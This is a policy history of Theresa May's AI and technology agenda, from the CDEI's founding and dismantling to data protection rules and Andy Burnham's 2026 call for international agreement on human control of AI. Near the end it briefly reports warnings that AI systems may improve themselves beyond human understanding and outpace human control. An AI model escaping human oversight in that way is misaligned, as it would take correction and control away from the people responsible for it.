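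The 2.7-point rise is also small beside May's target. NHS England's *Cancer Registration Statistics, England, 2024* counts 373,574 new cancers that year, and the 13 types make up about three quarters of them. The rise therefore means about 7,500 extra early diagnoses a year in England, whereas May wanted 50,000 across the UK from four cancers alone.

NHS England attributed the improvement to public awareness campaigns and new approaches to screening, and these figures do not show that AI contributed. Software of the kind May described was still at the research stage in January 2025, when HDR UK's *£10m to develop new AI tools for predicting risk of cancer* (2025) announced a programme to build it. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *One million more scans to help catch cancer sooner* (2026) credited AI, along with 125 more scanners, with helping the NHS carry out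 a million extra scans a year. More scans may lead to earlier diagnoses, but the number of scans does not measure how many cancers are diagnosed early.

The government's National Cancer Plan of February 2026 aims to raise the share of cancers diagnosed early by at least 20 percentage points from its 2019 level by 2035. That would bring the share to roughly three in four, May's target, seven years after her deadline.

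### The offer on European research

In the same speech, May made what Chemistry World's *Britain ready to pay to stay in Euratom and EU research programme* called the first firm commitment on research co-operation after Brexit. She wanted the option of "full association" with the successor to Horizon 2020, the EU's main research fund, and with the research arm of Euratom, the European nuclear body. Britain would pay its share and expect a suitable level of influence in return. The University of Nottingham's *Brexit Update* (2018) noted that Israel and Turkey already had this kind of status.

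Jones welcomed the offer but also wanted the Home Office, which May had once led, to be more open to foreign researchers. May promised that Britain would still attract them after Brexit. Agreement on the research programmes took much longer than she had hoped. Britain joined Horizon Europe, the successor fund, in January 2024, after a long dispute with the EU over Northern Ireland. Rishi Sunak's government chose to stay out of the Euratom programme.

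### How the Industrial Strategy ended

The Industrial Strategy outlasted May's premiership by less than two years. In March 2021 the Treasury replaced the strategy with its *Plan for Growth*. A notice on *Forging our future* (2018), the May government's own account of the strategy's progress, says ministers "transitioned" the strategy into the new plan because the economy had changed. Kwasi Kwarteng, who had become Business Secretary that January, also closed the Industrial Strategy Council, the independent body that checked whether the policies were working.

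Kwarteng, a free-market Conservative, complained with some justification that the strategy had no unifying theme. It had five "foundations", four Grand Challenges and a growing number of sector deals. Its main policies ranged from charging points for electric cars to professional development for teachers, so it is difficult to tell what the government had decided not to do.

Giles Wilkes, who had worked on the strategy in Number 10, has put more weight on how quickly governments abandon such plans. He thinks the plans need clear aims and lasting support from the Prime Minister and the Treasury, and that without this support a new minister drops them before anyone can tell whether they worked. The AI programme fits his argument better than Kwarteng's. Its purpose was fairly clear, and the parts with their own budgets and staff, such as the doctoral centres and the Office for AI, outlasted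 the strategy.

The two AI bodies lasted until Sunak reorganised the departments in February 2023. He moved the Office for AI into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which later absorbed it into its AI policy directorate. The AI Council closed the same year. Ministers turned for expert advice to a taskforce on advanced AI led by the investor Ian Hogarth, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute employs technical staff to test models for dangerous capabilities, whereas the Council had represented industry and universities and encouraged the use of AI.

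Keir Starmer's Labour government revived industrial strategy in June 2025 with a ten-year plan, the *Modern Industrial Strategy*, which again included AI among the technologies in its eight priority sectors. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to give a new Industrial Strategy Council a legal basis, which would make it harder for a later minister to close it as Kwarteng had closed May's.

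## What did May mean by safe and ethical AI, and what became of it?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 January 2018, May called for the "safe, ethical and innovative deployment" of AI. She did not define these terms. Her one example was that algorithms should not repeat their developers' biases, and she left the rest to a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Ministers promised to make the CDEI independent by law but never did, and in January 2025 they divided its staff among other teams.

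### The Davos speech

At Davos in 2017, May argued that free trade would lose public support if too few people gained from it. She made a similar argument about technology there a year later, as recorded in the official transcript, the UK government's *PM's speech at Davos 2018* (2018). She said many people feared losing their jobs to technology, or worried about what others with "malevolent intentions" might do with it. She connected these fears to technology in general, not AI in particular. She said electricity and factories had also seemed unsettling at first, but people had found ways to make them work for everyone.

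May spoke mostly hopefully about AI in the speech. She said that in one test machine learning had cut unnecessary breast cancer operations by a third, and she looked forward to self-driving cars that would reduce road deaths. For workers whose jobs disappeared, she offered a National Retraining Scheme and better technical education. Her remarks on Uber are probably the best guide to how she wanted to regulate new technology. She said the company had "got things wrong" on safety and workers' protections, but she wanted to enforce standards and keep the service running.

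She asked technology companies to deal with terrorist and child abuse material faster, and eventually to remove it automatically. She urged investors to consider the social effects of the companies they owned, as some Facebook and Twitter shareholders had done that month by demanding more information about abuse on the two platforms. She wanted governments to share rules for the digital world, and here she spent three sentences on rules for AI. She said that algorithms should not perpetuate "the human biases of their developers", that the CDEI would work with other countries on a common approach, and that Britain would join the Forum's new AI council.

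Bias was a sensible example, but developers' own prejudices are only one source of it. A system can also learn bias from records of past decisions. Foxglove later alleged that this had happened with the visa streaming tool, which May's old department was using when she spoke. Her request for automatic removal would also have let software decide what people could publish, and she did not discuss what should happen when it made mistakes.

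### Doubts about Britain's claim to lead

The World Economic Forum, which hosted the speech, led its press release, *Prime Minister Theresa May Says UK is Open for Trade with Countries* (2018), with trade and harmful online content rather than AI. The BBC's *UK PM seeks 'safe and ethical' artificial intelligence* focused on AI and quoted May as calling it one of the "greatest tests of leadership for our time". Those words are not in the official transcript, so they may come from extracts that Number 10 released in advance.

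The BBC doubted whether Britain could lead. Google had just chosen France for a new AI research centre, Facebook was doubling the size of its Paris laboratory, and the consultancy Eurasia Group had described a "two-way race" between the United States and China. Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, pointed out that the scientists behind Britain's best-known successes worked for Amazon and Google. He also raised the concern that Britain would agonise over the ethics while China went ahead with developing AI.

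May mainly wanted Britain to lead in setting rules for AI, which a country can do without being home to the largest companies. But it does need other governments and foreign companies to listen, and an advisory body could not compel them to.

Scientists were more welcoming. Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired a study of data governance for two national academies, called the CDEI a chance for Britain to lead internationally. In the Royal Society's *Prime Minister speech on national centre for ethical oversight of AI* (2018), she advised the centre to work in the open and concentrate on future problems, since existing bodies already handled much of what was needed at the time.

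### From manifesto promise to advisory body

The idea of a data ethics body came from the Conservative Party's 2017 election manifesto, *Forward, Together*, in which May named fast-changing technology as one of five "giant challenges". The party promised a Data Use and Ethics Commission to advise regulators and Parliament on how to prevent the abuse of data, according to *UK electoral manifestos set out conflicting regulatory visions*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A month later the British Academy and the Royal Society, the two academies behind Leyser's study, called for a body to steward the development of data governance.

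The government announced the CDEI in the November 2017 Budget, with £9 million in funding. By then it had changed the body's audience and purpose, so that the CDEI would advise ministers and promote innovation as well as ethics.

DCMS consulted on the details in 2018. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) summarises the more than 100 responses. Most respondents agreed that the CDEI should not be a regulator. Some businesses complained that the plans focused too much on ethics, while some charities and academics feared that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge it. Ministers replied that ethics and innovation supported each other, because clear ethical guidelines would give companies the confidence to innovate. They accepted that the two aims could conflict over data sharing, and left the CDEI to find solutions.

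The CDEI's job was to look for gaps in regulation, set out good practice and recommend action. Its chair had to agree the annual work programme with the Culture Secretary, so ministers had a say in what it investigated. Liam Byrne, Labour's digital spokesman, welcomed the CDEI but argued that voluntary codes alone would not stop algorithms from reproducing old injustices. He also criticised its lack of a legal basis, as the UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* records.

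May's government commissioned two studies from the CDEI, one on how companies use data to shape what people see online and one on bias in algorithmic decisions. The CDEI published both final reports in 2020, after she had left office. In the first, it recommended that the planned online harms regulator oversee the targeting of content. For the second, it examined recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, and recommended a legal duty on public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about people. That duty would probably have covered the visa streaming tool.

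In 2021 ministers introduced a weaker measure, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It gave public bodies a common format for describing such tools, but they did not have to use it. A former CDEI board member later said that central government had not adopted it widely, according to the news site The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Ministers made the standard mandatory for government departments in February 2024.

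### The legal basis that never came

In June 2018 the UK government promised to put the CDEI on a "statutory footing as soon as possible", which would have meant an Act of Parliament setting out its role. Ministers called this critical to its independence and authority. A minister who wants to close or redirect a body with its own Act usually has to go back to Parliament.

By November the promise had softened to "the earliest appropriate opportunity". In February 2019 Roger Taylor, chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), told MPs that a shortage of parliamentary time would delay the change until at least 2020, as Research Professional News reported. That March the CDEI was an expert committee with no separate legal identity, according to its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019).

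Brexit and the lack of a majority explain the delay under May, but not the later decision to drop the plan. Boris Johnson won an 80-seat majority in December 2019 and could have passed a short bill on the CDEI. Instead, his data minister, John Whittingdale, announced in the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) that its existing status was "adequate". The CDEI would not report to Parliament separately from DCMS. Its main job would be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice, whereas the manifesto four years earlier had promised advice to Parliament on preventing abuse.

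### How the CDEI disappeared

In September 2023 the government closed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI)'s advisory board of eight outside experts. The Record described this as a sacking, while the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) said that the members' terms had ended. Both accounts are partly true. The members had served on fixed terms since 2021, but one of them had assumed that the board would continue, and its interim chair, Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge, said that nobody had discussed the closure with him.

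DSIT, which by then ran the CDEI, said it would draw on a broader group of experts. Under that arrangement, officials choose whom to ask and when. The board's members had come through the public appointments process and kept minutes of their meetings, so the CDEI lost much of its remaining independence when the board closed.

A former senior CDEI official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". By then the CDEI had worked under four Prime Ministers and seven secretaries of state. The latest Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was preparing an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and had set up Ian Hogarth's taskforce on advanced AI. The anonymous board member said the taskforce was interested in generative AI and long-term national security, whereas the CDEI worked on tools already in everyday use. A government could reasonably have paid for both, since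 the risks were different and the CDEI was small.

In February 2024 ministers renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, to reflect its mission "more accurately", according to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). The new name, which dropped the word "ethics", was more accurate because the unit helped organisations adopt AI.

Keir Starmer's government split up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) lists where its people went, all within DSIT. Specialists in the public sector's use of AI joined the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees the state's online services. Those working on AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as its makers claim, joined the AI Opportunities Unit. The team that studied public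 attitudes moved to Digital Inclusion.

DSIT lasted another 18 months. Andy Burnham, who had spoken for Labour on May's surveillance bill, became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up the department within days. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns AI strategy, the public sector's adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Science went to an enlarged business department. DCMS got online safety and the Government Digital Service, so any former CDEI staff still in that service are back in the department that founded it.

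Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services, whereas three departments with wider responsibilities would now have to co-ordinate. The case for the change is that AI policy needs the Prime Minister's authority, but Dunlop noted that the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it too worked from the Cabinet Office.

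### Which rules became law

May's Digital Charter was a non-binding programme based on principles, including that people should have the same rights online as offline and that companies should respect personal data. The manifesto had promised a legal framework to make companies follow such principles, and ministers eventually wrote one for online safety.

In April 2019 DCMS and the Home Office published the Online Harms White Paper. It proposed a "duty of care", a legal obligation on companies to take reasonable steps to protect their users from harm, with an independent regulator to enforce it. May had said in Davos that platforms were no longer "just passive hosts" but that the law for publishers did not fit them well either. The duty of care was her government's answer to that problem. The proposal led to the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces with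 fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The Data Protection Act 2018 came closer to regulating AI directly. Together with the EU's new data protection rules, which took effect the same week, it restricted decisions made by a computer alone that had legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation could make them only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. Even then, the person could usually ask a human to reconsider.

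These protections applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. By the Home Office's account, an officer made the final decision on every visa application, so the streaming tool fell outside them. In 2025 Parliament relaxed the rules to let organisations make more decisions automatically if they tell people and let them challenge the result. It kept tighter limits for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

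### The Lords committee and the international principles

A House of Lords committee on AI reported in April 2018, three months after Davos. It agreed with ministers that a general law on AI would be premature, but went further than May on what ethical AI required. It proposed five principles for a national code, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. It also argued that organisations should not use a system that substantially affected someone's life unless the system could provide a full explanation of its decisions.

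In its reply that June, the government resisted the demand for explanations and warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter useful applications. It also refused to change the military's definition of an autonomous weapon. The peers had complained that the definition differed from those of other countries because it covered only machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No such weapon existed, so Britain could say it had no plans to build one while developing systems that other governments would call autonomous.

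The Lords considered the subject again in December 2020. They praised the range of advisory bodies but found too little co-ordination between them. They wanted a cabinet committee to direct AI policy, and Burnham announced one dedicated to AI in November 2026.

May's officials achieved more abroad. Britain worked with the World Economic Forum on guidelines for governments buying AI and published them in 2020. In May 2019 it joined the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in adopting principles that AI should be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. That June, the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's at its Osaka summit, which May attended as outgoing Prime Minister. These agreements gave her the "common understanding" she had asked for in Davos, but none of them binds a government or a company.

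### From bias to human control

Burnham instead emphasises that humans must always keep control of AI systems, as he told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warns that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people cannot fully understand. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people could tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work.

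The AI Security Institute made the technical case, saying that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The dangers May described in 2018 all came from people: biased developers, terrorists, and companies that neglected their users or workers. Burnham still worries about misuse, and said the attackers who hit the welfare department's computers that month had probably used AI tools. But he also treats the systems themselves as a danger. That idea was already familiar in 2018, and the BBC's report on May's speech cited Stephen Hawking's warning about human extinction. Most AI systems then did a single task, however, and bias was already affecting people.

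The nearest thing May's government had to human control of AI was the right to ask a person to reconsider an automated decision. This can help someone refused a loan by a computer, but it would not help if developers could not control their own system.

Burnham's methods are closer to May's than his warnings are. Like her, he is seeking an international agreement and asking companies to co-operate with a British expert body. That body, the AI Security Institute, can test the companies' models, which the CDEI never did.

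Bias also remains a problem. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, calls the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. Some respondents had complained of a crowded field in 2018, when ministers were setting up the CDEI to find the gaps in it. The committee also objected that developers can too easily pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, none of which May's government had proposed.
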